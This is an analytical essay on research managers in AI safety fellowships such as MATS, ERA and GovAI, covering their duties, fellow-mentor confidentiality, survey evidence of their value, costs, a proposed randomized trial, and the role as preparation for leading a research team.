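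In autumn 2023 MATS tried a different approach with Ethan Perez, a mentor from Anthropic. His fellows were in the extension phase, when fellows continue their projects after the main programme. As Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, describe it, a member of staff held a compulsory meeting with each of them every week and asked about four things:

- how the project was going
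- what was holding it up most
- how much computing power they were using and whether they needed more
- whether they had any feedback for Perez

The staff member condensed the answers into a weekly report for Perez. Meeting all of his fellows also let the staff member spot problems the fellows shared. Perez said the notes gave him "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins" and included concerns he wished he had heard about earlier.

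He gave no examples, but other mentors did after the next programme. One heard about fellows' small doubts and dissatisfactions from the research manager in time to deal with them at the next meeting, and thought they would otherwise have come out much later or never. Another switched from group to individual meetings because of feedback that fellows had given the research manager. The fellows could have told their mentors directly but hadn't.

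The pilot had only one mentor, who helped run it, and no comparison group. Perez might have learned some of this from a form with the same four questions, with almost no effort. But people tend to write on forms that everything is fine. Avery Griffin, a former research manager, says in a MATS recruitment post that great research managers learn to find out in 30 minutes what a fellow is thinking about but not mentioning.

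MATS made research management its main form of individual support that winter. Of the 56 fellows who answered the final survey, 92% had met a research manager at least once, whereas 82% of all fellows had used Scholar Support the previous summer. The survey may have missed some of the least engaged fellows, so the true increase could be smaller.

### Ten weeks with a research manager

Suppose a fellow called Jonas is studying whether a language model behaves better when it recognises a test. His mentor meets him for 30 minutes a week. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months*, by a research manager at MATS, describes 30 minutes as the default, though some mentors offer an hour or more. Jonas and his mentor discuss only the research, and his research manager, Helen, helps with everything else.

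On Monday Helen meets Jonas for half an hour. He had planned three experiments for last week and finished one, because cleaning the data took four days. They cut this week's goals to one experiment and one graph. Then she asks what result would convince him his idea is wrong. He can't think of one, so the experiment may not be worth running yet.

Next they prepare for Wednesday's meeting with the mentor. Jonas has five questions. Helen asks which answers would change what he does on Thursday, and only two would, so he puts those first. She doesn't need to know much about language models to do this. Cameron Holmes, a research manager, writes in *About my Job* that he can often help when he knows a project only as "The Project With Alice", by asking about priorities, collaborators and what the fellow is unsure of.

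Jonas also mentions that he has nearly used up his computing budget, has been sleeping badly and finds his mentor's quick spoken comments hard to follow. After the meeting, Helen sorts out the computing budget with MATS and comments on a draft of his introduction. She also writes the mentor a short note about the finished experiment, the delay and the two questions, but doesn't mention Jonas's sleep. She asks Jonas whether she can tell the mentor that he would prefer written comments, and he agrees.

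A research manager's work changes over the programme, which lasted ten weeks for MATS's autumn 2026 cohort. In the programmes that Rocket and colleagues describe, every fellow had to hand in a research plan at the halfway point, setting out a danger from AI, how the research might reduce it, and a project with specific steps. Research managers ran a workshop on the plan. One mentor was glad to leave the structure of such documents to the research manager and comment only on the content. At the end of the programme, each fellow gave a ten-minute talk, which MATS staff helped them rehearse.

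Towards the end, Helen and Jonas talk more about what he will do next. She might suggest people to contact, read a grant application or hold a mock interview. More than 80% of MATS fellows now get an extension of six to 12 months. Mentors have tended to meet fellows less often during extensions, and Holmes says research managers can have more room then to comment on the research itself.

Some fellows want much less than this. Holmes has had working relationships that amounted to little more than a weekly progress check.

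### Fifteen skill points

Holmes lists eight kinds of help he tries to offer: project management, life coaching and people management, research supervision, help with papers, career coaching, technical and professional development, introductions to other researchers, and logistics. He doesn't claim to provide them all to everyone. Research managers at MATS have compared their strengths by imagining that each has 15 points to divide among four skills, as in a role-playing game. The table shows how Holmes divided his own points, with an example of how each skill might help Jonas.

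| Skill | Holmes's points | How it might help Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| People management | 6 | Getting him to raise a problem with his mentor |
| Research supervision | 4 | Pointing out that his experiment needs a control |
| Project management | 3 | Cutting three experiments to one |
| Life coaching | 2 | Working out why he isn't sleeping |

Holmes studied aerospace engineering, then spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance. He says his colleagues have very different strengths. One current research manager at MATS has a doctorate in AI-assisted music creation and worked as a machine-learning engineer, so he could probably find a bug in Jonas's code faster than Holmes could. Holmes thinks part of the skill is knowing your own strengths and quickly seeing where they match what a fellow needs.

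It's unclear how much research experience a research manager needs. *Advice for budding research managers* says that wanting to help people matters most and that the rest can be learnt. In its recruitment post, MATS insists on technical knowledge as well as friendliness. Mentors seem to lean towards MATS's view, since 40% of those who had a research manager in winter 2023–24 suggested that theirs could have more research experience.

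How much a research manager needs to know about the subject probably depends on the mentor. If Jonas could message his mentor every day, Helen could safely ignore the statistics. If he had 30 minutes a week with his mentor, he might spend six days on a flawed experiment before anyone qualified looked at it, and a research manager who noticed the flaw on Monday would save him most of the week. ERA's 2023 fellows also varied in how much subject knowledge they needed from their research manager, and for some this knowledge shaped the whole project.

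MATS now looks for applicants with a speciality in theory, engineering, management or communication. A team with all four can lend Jonas an engineer for an afternoon, but it is Helen's job to recognise that he needs one.

### Who manages the research managers

Research managers mostly work alone with fellows, so their mistakes are hard for others to see. At MATS, a senior research manager leads three or four research managers, meets each one every week and takes over questions they can't settle. The senior research manager also meets weekly with the research director or the London director to report which fellows and projects are in trouble.

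Holmes did this job in London. He took on half as many fellows as before and spent less than half his time on direct research management. He spent the rest on his own team and on projects for MATS, such as finding an office and setting up a catering system.

He also ran a weekly session in which the London team discussed difficult cases without naming the fellows. Suppose one of Helen's fellows wants to change mentors but hasn't told his current one. Helen could encourage him to tell the mentor, offer to join the conversation, or ask the senior research manager to handle it. A colleague who has dealt with the same situation may know that joining the conversation tends to go wrong. New research managers can learn from far more cases in these sessions than from their own few fellows. A new team lead in a small organisation, who may be the only manager there besides the founders, rarely gets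 anything similar.

According to MATS's 2025 job advertisement *Senior Research Manager*, each such team supports roughly 20 to 64 fellows. If the senior manager has no fellows of her own, each member of a team of four would support between five and 16. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager, assumes about six in a rough calculation. At Holmes's rate of 90 minutes per fellow, six fellows take nine hours a week and 16 take 24 hours, not counting time spent with mentors.

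Seniors are also responsible for their team's results, measured by feedback from fellows, feedback from mentors and how many fellows complete the required assignments. Using fellows' feedback could encourage research managers to be agreeable. Holmes already finds it hard to challenge fellows' plans, and a fellow who has just been told that his project is making no progress may give a lower rating that week.

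### How other fellowships do it

ERA's 2023 fellows arrived without a mentor, whereas MATS chooses its mentors first and lets them choose their fellows. ERA's research managers therefore began work well before the programme. They helped to select the fellows, turned each proposal into a workable project and helped to find a suitable expert to advise on it. To define a project, ERA suggests asking who should be involved, what success looks like, when the work is due, where the fellow can get help, why the project matters and how to do it. Research managers also had fellows write down how their work was supposed to reduce risk, so that if a project later failed, the fellow could check which assumption was wrong.

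ERA published estimates of how long all this took:

| Task | Hours per fellow |
|---|---|
| Discussing and reading about the project, mostly beforehand | 2–5 in total |
| Weekly meeting | 1 a week |
| Preparing for the meeting | 0.5 a week |
| Feedback on text or code | 0–0.5 a week |
| Discussing ideas and careers | 0–1 a week |
| Chance conversations and messages | 0–1.5 a week |
| Feedback on the finished work | 1–2 in total |

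These add up to between 1.5 and 4.5 hours a week, or 15 to 43 hours per fellow over an eight-week programme. Holmes's 90 minutes is at the bottom of this range. The chance conversations took longer than ERA's staff had expected, and some fellows valued them more than anything else their research manager did.

Research managers often used the weekly meetings to correct overconfident plans. ERA gives the example of someone who plans to save time by using code from a library that doesn't contain it. A sample agenda for the second week begins with urgent questions and the midpoint presentation, followed by how the fellow's goals have changed, any other topics and, finally, specific tasks.

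Some fellows thought their research managers were too junior. One fellow and their research manager disagreed about how ambitious the project should be. Another fellow felt that their research manager wasn't very invested, apparently because the two saw the world differently. ERA says it first advertised the job as "Cause Area Lead", which may have attracted people more interested in a subject than in managing. It also doubts that more senior people would have wanted the job.

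Two years later, ERA's *Join the Team* advertised research manager roles covering up to 15 projects, either full-time or for 10 to 20 hours a week. A manager working 20 hours a week with 15 fellows could give each one 80 minutes a week, slightly less than the 2023 minimum. A spring 2026 listing with the same location and pay, *AI Research Managers, Technical, Governance, or Technical AI Governance*, specifies five to eight projects, which seems more realistic. ERA now has 16 research managers across three programmes, including a former astrophysicist and a nuclear safeguards specialist.

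Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, started with much the same model. Tilman Räuker, who co-wrote ERA's account, later handled enquiries about research-manager jobs at Pivotal, which may explain the similarity. For Pivotal's winter 2025 programme, research managers helped select fellows and paired them with mentors. By mid-2026, applicants were choosing from a list of mentors, and research managers met fellows weekly to discuss the scope of their projects, obstacles and careers. The cohort had about 25 fellows. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* recommends the overview of the job's responsibilities in Pivotal's *Guide to Research Management*.

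*Research Manager, AI Safety*, from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) in Massachusetts, allocates 70% of the manager's time to fellows and 30% to designing reading groups, inviting speakers and similar work. Job candidates do a paid task taken from the role, such as commenting on a research proposal. In *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the manager also grades applications and interviews candidates for a programme that gets nearly 20,000 applications a year for around 100 places.

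| Employer and year | Fellows per manager | Full-time pay | Contract | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2026 | About 6, by Filan's estimate | $130,000–180,000 or £85,000–130,000 | Full-time, no end date given | 2–5 years in research, management or mentoring |
| ERA, 2025 | Up to 15 | £62,000–75,000 | Six months, renewable | Strong knowledge of AI safety and experience judging proposals |
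| Pivotal, 2024 | Not given | £42,000 | Until March 2025, extendable | Knowledge of AI safety, AI governance or biosecurity |
| CBAI, 2026 | Not given | $100,000–145,000 | At least a year expected | Substantial research or analysis |
| GovAI, 2026 | 10–15 | £83,000–105,000 | Full-time, no end date given | Project management; research experience preferred |

Pay has probably risen since Pivotal's 2024 advertisement. *Research Manager, AI Governance*, a listing for a part-time London job in spring 2026, offers the equivalent of £58,500 to £70,000 for looking after 8 to 14 fellows.

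The length of the contract may matter more than the salary. At ERA's top rate, six months at 20 hours a week pays about £18,750. Such a contract could suit a researcher between jobs, and some take this work partly to prepare for leading a team. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* describes jobs of about three months in which one research manager supports five groups, each with a mentor and three or four junior researchers. It also warns that the work can be emotionally draining and that the research manager's own projects stall.

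Short contracts mean the fellowship has to keep training new research managers. ERA names 18 former research managers, none of whom is among its current 16. A research manager who stays for several cohorts can tell Jonas that most fellows are behind schedule in week four, and what the successful ones did about it. One MATS fellow valued this kind of knowledge.

### Influence without authority

CBAI tells applicants that research managers "won't set research directions or objectives", because mentors and fellows do that. ERA has given its research managers more control. In 2025 it wanted them to direct and shape projects, and sometimes to act as mentors. Most research managers have a level of control between these two. If they think a fellow's project is hopeless, they can say so, ask what would change the fellow's mind and suggest that the fellow raise it with the mentor. The project still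 continues if the mentor and fellow both want it to.

A research manager has no say over anyone's pay or performance review, and can't make a mentor spend more time with a fellow. In winter 2023–24, one MATS fellow had a remote mentor who, in the last few weeks, met them once a week for 20 to 30 minutes and gave almost no help with the project. In a case like this, the research manager can ask the mentor for more time, find another researcher to help, or tell the senior research manager. MATS's leaders choose the mentors, so a complaint may affect whom they invite next time, but by then the fellow will have left.

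Much of a research manager's influence therefore comes from knowing things that the fellow and the mentor haven't told each other.

### Supporting fellows and reporting on them

MATS gave up the air gap because strict confidentiality "leaves too much value on the table", as Rocket and colleagues put it. It would help mentors to know how their fellows were doing, and help fellows to have support staff who understood what the mentors wanted. Under the new policy, research managers would summarise a fellow's progress for the mentor only with the fellow's consent. Holmes also removes anything sensitive from the notes he passes on.

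But the reason for the air gap remains. In winter 2023–24, extensions still depended partly on a mentor's endorsement, along with the grade for the research plan and whether the fellow had found outside funding. A fellow who needs that endorsement may not feel free to refuse consent. And if Jonas refuses, a mentor who gets full reports on three other fellows and a thin one on him will wonder why.

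Reports could also make honest fellows look worse. Suppose Jonas tells Helen about every setback, while another fellow with just as many says everything is fine. Even if Helen accurately passes on what both fellows say, the mentor may conclude that Jonas is the weaker researcher. Once fellows realise this, they'll tell Helen less, and her reports will become less useful to the mentor.

The Perez pilot's question about feedback for the mentor raises a similar problem, because a mentor with two or three fellows can usually guess who made a complaint even if the research manager leaves out the name.

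MATS had a separate community manager for problems such as burnout and conflicts with mentors, and aimed to keep that support separate from evaluation where appropriate. So Jonas has someone else to talk to. However, MATS also expects senior research managers to report conflicts and wellbeing concerns promptly to the head of the community team. According to *Advice for budding research managers*, the job also includes helping MATS track how engaged its participants are. What Jonas tells Helen can therefore reach people besides his mentor.

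One reader of the summer retrospective suggested giving mentors anonymous figures, such as the share of fellows suffering from depression. With 60 fellows, mentors would learn what to watch for without finding out who was affected. The figures wouldn't help a mentor who needs to know promptly that a particular fellow has stopped making progress.

Helen can reduce the conflict by explaining at the first meeting what she reports and to whom, and by showing Jonas each note before she sends it so that he can correct mistakes and take things out. This takes a few minutes a week, and his consent to each note means more than general permission given on the first day. To find out whether this is enough, MATS could ask former fellows, once their mentors no longer have any say over their future, what they withheld from their research managers.

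## How much research managers help fellows and mentors

MATS has asked its fellows and mentors what research management was worth to them. The most detailed published answers are nearly three years old and come from winter 2023–24, the first full programme with research managers. Since then, MATS's cohorts have grown from 63 fellows to about 120, and its research managers have had time to improve.

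### What fellows and mentors reported

At the end of the ten weeks, Rocket and colleagues asked fellows to estimate the benefit in three ways:

- by what percentage research management had "changed the amount you accomplished during MATS"
- how many more productive hours they had over the ten weeks because of the meetings (someone who gained two hours a week would answer 20)
- how large a grant, received instead of the meetings, would have been worth the same to them, "knowing what you know now"

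Mentors answered the same questions.

| | Fellows, average | Fellows, median | Mentors, average | Mentors, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra accomplished | 14% | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| Extra productive hours | 21 | 10 | 8.9 | 4 |
| Equivalent grant | $1,711 | $1,000 | $5,900 | $3,000 |

Of the 63 fellows, 56 filled in the final survey. MATS published totals and averages, and dividing the totals by the averages suggests that about 56 fellows and 15 mentors put a value on the meetings.

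Fellows' answers to the two questions don't fit together very well. A fellow who works 40 hours a week puts in 400 hours over the programme, so accomplishing 10% more should be like gaining 40 hours, but the median fellow reported gaining 10 hours. Rocket and colleagues call the two questions "functionally similar", which makes the gap harder to explain. One explanation is that research managers mostly change what fellows do with their time. If a manager talks a fellow out of two pointless experiments, the fellow works the same hours and gets more done. Another is that fellows chose 10% as a round number to indicate that the support seemed fairly helpful.

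Fellows gave an average of 7.9 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend research management to future fellows, for a net promoter score of +23. MATS as a whole got 9.2 and +74. The median fellow considered research management a small part of the programme's value and mentorship a significant part. One experienced researcher working alone appreciated help with ideas for the research plan but didn't think the meetings were otherwise a great use of time. Another fellow, whose research manager had sorted out serious problems within a group, said MATS would not have been nearly as valuable without her.

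Mentors gave research management 7.7 out of 10 and a net promoter score of +7. There were about 15 mentors, so enthusiasts outnumbered critics by one. But anyone who answers 6 or below counts as a critic, and every mentor who answered wanted to keep working with a research manager. Only one asked for a different person. One mentor thought he and his fellow would probably have settled on the same research direction without the research manager, but would have taken longer.

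Fellows who used the optional coaching that MATS offered the previous summer reported a median gain of 8 productive hours over eight weeks, according to Rocket and colleagues. That is an hour a week, the same as the winter fellows reported, so the switch to research management may have helped mainly by reaching more fellows and keeping mentors informed. However, only about 30 of the 49 fellows who used the coaching seem to have answered the question about hours, and the others may have gained less.

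### Could mentors have done it instead?

A research manager adds less if the mentor would otherwise have given the same help. Rocket and colleagues asked winter fellows how much of their research manager's value their mentor could have provided in the same amount of extra time, and whether the mentor would have been willing to spend it. Only 7% of fellows, about four people, thought their mentor probably or certainly would have stepped in and done better.

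That is encouraging, but it doesn't mean the other 93% benefited, because MATS counted research management as an improvement whenever the mentor couldn't or wouldn't have replaced it. A fellow who got nothing from the meetings would count as better off if their mentor had no time to spare.

The mentors' answers suggest more overlap. All who responded said they could have provided some of the value themselves. When asked whether they would have spent the time, 57% said probably not, 36% said probably and 7% said almost certainly. Those percentages are consistent with 14 respondents, six of whom expected they would have done some of the work. Part of what fellows credit to their research managers would therefore probably have happened without them.

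Mentors would have had to use their own time to give fellows this help, and 95% of mentors said that taking on another fellow would have slowed their own projects. Even when a mentor is willing to help, fellows may not ask, because they are reluctant to admit problems to someone who helps decide whether they can stay on.

The summer survey asked fellows how much of the coaching's value their mentor could have provided with enough time. 35% said little or none, 50% said some and 15% said nearly all. Just over half doubted that their mentor would have given them more time. Coaches worked separately from mentors at that point, so this comparison doesn't include the benefit of passing information between them.

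### Filan's calculation

In MATS's recruitment post, Daniel Filan gives a later figure: fellows estimate that research management helps them get 18% more done on average. He doesn't say how many fellows answered or which cohorts they came from. If a research manager has about six fellows, he reasons, the manager adds roughly as much as one more fellow would:

6 × 18% = 108%

The 108% is relative to the output of one fellow without a research manager, because each fellow compared their output with what they would have produced without a manager. An additional MATS fellow would also have a research manager, and so would produce 118% as much as an unsupported fellow. The manager therefore adds as much output as 0.92 ordinary MATS fellows (1.08 / 1.18). The table repeats this calculation with the winter 2023–24 figures.

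| Gain per fellow | Added output, in unsupported fellows | Added output, in ordinary MATS fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (later average) | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| 14% (winter average) | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 10% (winter median) | 0.60 | 0.55 |

If everyone's answer is accurate, the average is the right figure, because a few fellows who gain a lot add a lot to the total. The median is safer if the largest answers are exaggerated, because a single answer of 100% among 56 adds nearly two percentage points to the average. In a comment on the recruitment post, a former fellow credits a research manager with improving their productivity and future outcomes by more than 100%. This fellow had done several research projects before MATS to compare it with.

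Filan says it is "plausible but not obvious" that the numbers can be taken at face value. That seems about right for the 10%, but the 18% is reliable only if fellows are good at estimating how they would have done in a programme they didn't attend.

### Comparing the value with the cost

MATS now offers research managers in Berkeley $130,000 to $180,000 a year, or $25,000 to $35,000 for ten weeks. In winter 2023–24 there were about three fellows per mentor, so a research manager with six fellows would have worked with two mentors. At the median valuations, the fellows' meetings were worth $6,000 in total and the mentors' benefit another $6,000, which together is less than half the manager's salary for the period. At the average valuations, the total is about $22,000, which is still less than the salary.

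Even these valuations may be high, because asking about an equivalent grant tends to produce large numbers. MATS took the question from Lynette Bye's *Effective Altruism Coaching 2020 Annual Review*. Her clients' average answer was $6,857, but they said they would have paid an average of only $774 themselves. Without the one answer of $100,000, the average grant would still have been about $5,250. Fewer clients answered the question about paying, so the two groups may differ. MATS didn't ask its fellows what they would have paid.

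However, what a fellow would pay is a poor guide to what a fellowship should pay. Fellows received $30 an hour that winter, and many were students. If a research manager helps a fellow write a better paper on deceptive AI systems, most of the benefit goes to other people. Mentors, who presumably earn more, put a much higher price on fewer hours.

A fellowship could instead compare hiring a research manager with spending the same money on more fellows. If the 14% is right, six fellows' gains add up to 0.74 of an ordinary fellow. A manager at the bottom of the pay range is then better value only if each extra fellow costs over $34,000 for the ten weeks. The winter stipend was $12,000, and housing, office space and computing power cost extra. More fellows also need more mentors, who are harder to find than money for stipends, so a fellowship might reasonably prefer the research manager even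 if both options were equally good value.

The comparison uses 2024 valuations and 2026 pay, and covers only the main programme. Research managers also support fellows during extensions and work on other projects between cohorts.

### Reasons to doubt the figures

Fellows had some reason to give generous ratings. In summer 2023 one fellow valued the coaching at $40,000, and MATS confirmed with that person that it wasn't a typo, so staff could evidently tell who had written each answer. (If about 30 people answered that question, this one answer makes up more than a third of the total.) If the winter survey worked the same way, fellows were rating people who had been kind to them and might read the answers. Fifty of them also applied for extensions, and MATS's leaders decided on those applications.

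Missing responses matter less, because even if the seven winter fellows who didn't answer had gained nothing, the average would fall from 14% to about 12%. The effect of missing mentor responses is harder to estimate because some mentors had no research manager that winter.

The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. To answer the questions, Jonas has to imagine ten weeks without Helen. He might have asked a friend to check on him every Monday, or muddled through until week three and then got organised. People are bad at such estimates, and they tend to report improvement when asked about it. In the trial of training for research mentors, most junior researchers reported an improvement even in untrained mentors.

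Hours are also a crude measure of research, because they don't reflect whether the project was worth doing. Some winter fellows and mentors reported no extra hours but still put a price on the meetings, so they must have valued something else about them.

Fellows also can't report help they didn't know they were missing. MATS's review of its spring 2024 extension describes fellows who set out to build on an earlier fellow's research, but nobody introduced them to that person. An early conversation could have saved them several weeks. One such introduction does more for a project than the median fellow's ten hours, but a research manager who fails to make it may still get an excellent rating.

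Averages across a cohort may not matter much. In a discussion of the summer 2023 programme, someone at MATS thought it plausible that between one and five fellows account for most of a cohort's impact. If so, the value of research management depends mainly on whether it helps those few. They may be the most independent fellows, who need it least, or they may be brilliant but disorganised and might need it more, and the surveys don't show which.

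### Other surveys

ERA surveyed its 2023 fellows anonymously, which removes some of the pressure to be polite, and a majority replied. It published themes instead of numbers. Fellows were mostly positive, and many particularly valued having a research manager who was available and took the initiative. Most got considerably more from discussing the content of their research with their mentor than with their research manager, but found both useful. Some wanted more reminders of their original, ambitious goals, and some wanted less of each weekly meeting to be planned in advance.

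ERA also found that fellows varied widely in how valuable they considered their research managers. It attributes this to how involved the mentor was, how much the research manager knew about the subject and how much support the fellow felt they needed. ERA warns that unhappy fellows may have been less likely to reply.

Fellows in MATS's spring 2024 extension seem to have found research management more helpful than they had in the main programme. MATS thinks this was largely because mentors were less involved by then. Some fellows needed little support, while others, especially junior ones with little experience with managers, weren't sure how best to use a research manager. Of the 36 fellows, 16 answered a survey near the end and 18 answered questions about five months later. Three of those 18 were unemployed, which MATS partly blames on its own failure to prepare them for leaving. It planned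 to offer more career coaching, so research managers may have been focusing on papers when some fellows needed more help finding a job.

Few MATS alumni seem to think of one-to-one support from staff as the main thing they got from the programme. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed alumni about what had made the programme useful to them, and 123 replied. Thirteen named this support, compared with 32 who named improved research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Some respondents had attended before MATS employed research managers, and "staff" could include the community manager. Research managers may also have helped some alumni improve their skills or CV. MATS says that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

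Other fellowships have published less. Alumni of GovAI's fellowships estimate that the program increased their impact on AI governance by about 40%, but this estimate covers the whole experience, including supervisors, seminars and having GovAI on their CV.

### A better test

A fellowship could learn more by randomly varying how much support fellows get. Half would have the usual weekly meeting with a research manager. The other half would fill in a weekly form with the four questions from Ethan Perez's pilot, and meet their research manager once a month or when they asked to. Mentors of both groups would get a weekly summary. Everyone could still go to the community manager about their health or a conflict.

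This would help fellowships decide how many fellows to assign to each research manager. Filan assumes about six at MATS, whereas GovAI plans for 10 to 15, and nobody has shown which is closer to the best number. The test would also examine whether the conversation matters or a form is enough.

Each research manager should have fellows from both groups, so that one unusually good manager can't make either group look better. All fellows who share a mentor should be in the same group, because a complaint from one may change how the mentor treats the others. MATS has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort, so keeping each mentor's fellows together wouldn't reduce the effective size of the trial much. The researchers should compare the groups as originally assigned, even if some fellows in the lighter group ask for weekly meetings. Otherwise the fellows who struggled most would be missing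 from that group's results.

The trial would need to run for several cohorts. If the standard deviation of fellows' output is half the average, a 14% gain is an effect size of 0.28, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 200 fellows in each group, or between three and four MATS cohorts. The true difference would probably be smaller, since the group with lighter support would still get some help. Detecting a 7% difference would take four times as many fellows. A single cohort could reliably detect only a gain of about 25% or more, which would still be enough to test the largest claimed benefits.

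Accounting for fellows' abilities at the start would help a little. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application information explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. If it explained a quarter of the variation in the trial, accounting for it would reduce the number of fellows needed by about a quarter. Running the trial during extensions might help more, since research management seems to matter most when mentors are less involved, and most fellows now get an extension.

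The main measure should be the quality of the finished research, graded by experts who don't know how much support each fellow had. MATS already grades research plans, but those grades would be a poor substitute. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (SRP and FRP are two versions of the plan) found that the grades had almost no correlation with whether fellows later published, and only a weak one with mentors' ratings. Research managers also help fellows prepare the plans, so fellows with more support might get better grades without doing better research.

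Mentors' ratings are easy to collect, but MATS (2026) found that mentors' scores for four qualities mostly reflect one overall impression, so the fellowship couldn't use them to tell what had improved. Mentors would also know how much support their fellows had, which could bias their ratings. The hours mentors spend with each fellow are more useful to measure. If mentors kept a rough record of these hours, the fellowship could see whether mentors step in when the research manager does less.

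## Research management as training for leading a team

Working as a research manager may be good practice for the managers themselves, even if they help fellows less than the surveys suggest. In 2026 a researcher who had managed six groups at MARS, an AI safety fellowship, argued that a short research-management contract can speed up the research careers of people who have done some research but don't yet have a full-time job. The researcher had since become a fellow at PIBBSS, which pairs people from varied research backgrounds with AI safety mentors, and was considering moving into research management permanently.

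### Three months with five groups

Suppose Jonas has finished his fellowship with a first-author paper but no job offer. He could spend the next three months on another fellowship, or as research manager for five groups. The author sees several advantages in the contract:

- Jonas would practise setting priorities, dividing up work, keeping morale up and getting results published, all of which he'll need if he ever has his own group.
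- He'd see five mentors' styles and five groups' mistakes at once. Taking part in five projects as a fellow would take more than a year.
- He could write on his CV that he managed five teams and that a leading conference and its workshops accepted three of their papers.
- He'd get to know five mentors and 15 to 20 fellows, who could recommend him or introduce him to their employers.

The author admits to arguing one side and being a little unfair to the fellowship option, but acknowledges the stalled research and the emotional strain. The author also thinks anyone without a first-author paper should probably get one first.

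The chance to watch five groups is probably the best reason for Jonas to take the contract, since most new leads have seen only a few supervisors at work. *What makes for good research managers, mentors, and leaders* also describes observing a range of leaders as part of becoming one. But in a 40-hour week he would have at most eight hours for each group, while a fellow has the whole week for one project. He might learn that a group fell behind in week four but not why its experiment failed.

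At least one employer would count Jonas's contract as leadership experience. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute, says in its job advertisement *Research Lead* (2026) that this experience can come from leading a team, mentoring graduate students or supporting early-career researchers through fellowships. It also wants a strong research record, a clear view of which directions matter most, and either a research agenda or the ability to develop one within months. The leadership requirement is probably the easiest of these to meet. Candidates spend about 50 hours on the selection process, which includes a talk to the research staff and a five-day paid trial.

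The network is less useful to Jonas if he wants a research job. As the author concedes, fellowships often work as internships, and mentors sometimes hire fellows who do well. A mentor who has seen Jonas run meetings can vouch for his organisational skills, but hasn't seen him choose an experiment.

Another fellowship would also develop some of a lead's skills. In winter 2023–24, Rocket and colleagues had MATS fellows rate their own research taste from 1 to 10, where 8 meant they could usually find and pursue fruitful directions independently and 10 meant "You could be a research team lead". The average rating rose by 1.35 points over the programme. The ratings were self-reported and there was no comparison group, but there is no similar figure for research managers.

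The pay can also be low. Principles of Intelligence, which runs PIBBSS, advertised a research-manager contract of about three months for its 2026–27 winter fellowship in Cape Town. It offered £6,000, presumably for the whole contract, for helping to look after about 24 fellows. By comparison, MATS fellows received $4,800 a month in winter 2023–24. The Cape Town job is also a trial for full-time employment, which makes the pay easier to accept for someone who wants to keep running fellowships. Someone who wants to keep doing research might prefer a part-time post of five to 20 hours a week, such as the one in *AI Research Managers, Technical, Governance, or Technical AI Governance*.

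Whether the contract makes Jonas an effective lead sooner depends on what he would otherwise be doing. If someone were about to give him a team, the contract would have to save him more than three months of learning on the job. More likely, nobody will offer him a team for a couple of years. Then the contract doesn't delay his start as a lead, but it takes three months he could have spent building the research record that gets him the job.

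### What a research manager still has to learn

If Helen, Jonas's research manager at MATS, leaves after a year to lead a team of four, some of the new job will be familiar to her.

| Part of the job | Practice Helen has had | What changes when she leads a team |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-ones | Weekly meetings with about six fellows | She works with the same people for years |
| Planning | Cutting goals to a realistic size and noticing delays | She decides which project gets people and computing power |
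| Feedback | Comments on plans and drafts | Her opinion affects pay and promotion |
| Conflict | Helping a fellow raise a problem with a mentor | She is often one side of the conflict, or has to settle it |
| Research direction | Questioning other people's plans | She chooses the agenda |
| Hiring | Little at MATS, more at some other fellowships | She picks permanent colleagues |
| Dismissal | None | She may have to do it |
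| Results | Feedback from fellows and mentors | She answers for the research |

Helen holds about 60 one-to-ones per cohort, meeting six fellows weekly for ten weeks. A lead with four people needs 15 weeks to hold as many, all with the same four. In two cohorts Helen starts working with 12 people, so she gets a lot of practice at winning trust quickly and working out what people aren't mentioning. She gets less practice at repairing a relationship, because if she handles a conversation with Jonas badly in week eight, he'll leave before she has to deal with the consequences.

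How much Helen learns about choosing projects depends on the fellowship. GovAI's fellows spend the first two of their 12 weeks exploring what to work on, with input from their supervisor and research manager. MATS allows research managers to join a project in a supporting role, and some have become co-authors. This is useful research experience, but Helen doesn't bear the consequences of the directions she suggests, and the mentor can overrule her if she's wrong about a project. As a lead, she might assign two people to a project for six months before finding out that it was a bad choice.

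Research managers also differ in how much practice they get at hiring. Those at ERA and GovAI help choose fellows, while mentors make most of those decisions at MATS. Even a research manager who interviews 30 applicants is filling places that last a few months, so a bad choice does much less harm than a bad permanent hire. Fellowships also have an end date, so if a fellow does poor work, Helen can wait for his fellowship to end and never has to fire him.

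The biggest change from research manager to team lead may be how success is measured. MATS can judge Helen partly by whether fellows found her helpful. A research manager who does everything right can deserve a good review even if the project has no effect on anyone. FAR.AI judges its research leads by whether AI labs and governments change how they act, and treats publications as useful but secondary.

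Line management starts with senior research managers, who supervise other research managers. Supervising them doesn't require having a research agenda. MATS says some of its research managers have grown into the senior role, and that in rare cases it hires people directly into it. Someone on a three-month contract is very unlikely to reach that level.

Helen's experience also helps an employer choosing a lead. Most candidates have a long research record but no record of managing people, which leads to the promotion mistakes that Benson and colleagues describe. Helen's fellows and mentors could tell an employer whether she noticed problems, gave honest feedback and kept her promises, which may be more useful than the title on her CV.

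### Wanting to help, or wanting to lead

Some research managers don't see the job as preparation for anything else. One at MATS, who puts wanting to help people first, thinks an interest in doing research is fine but unnecessary. This person finds doing research unsatisfying and sees research management as a good medium- or long-term career with plenty left to learn, but doubts that multi-year plans make much sense while AI is changing work so quickly.

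Others at MATS have similar motives. In MATS's recruitment post, Daniel Filan says he decided against a research career after starting a doctorate in AI, but had enjoyed being around researchers and talking about their work. Avery Griffin says the job was "all about the people", and Jeffrey Heninger, a former plasma physicist, describes it as somewhere between researching and teaching.

If they are right about what the job takes, somebody who does it mainly for the CV may do it badly. For example, a research manager who would rather be running his own experiments may cut short a conversation about why a fellow isn't sleeping, leaving the fellow without help. But many researchers can't know whether they enjoy the work until they try it, and the person who argued for the contract liked it enough to think about staying.

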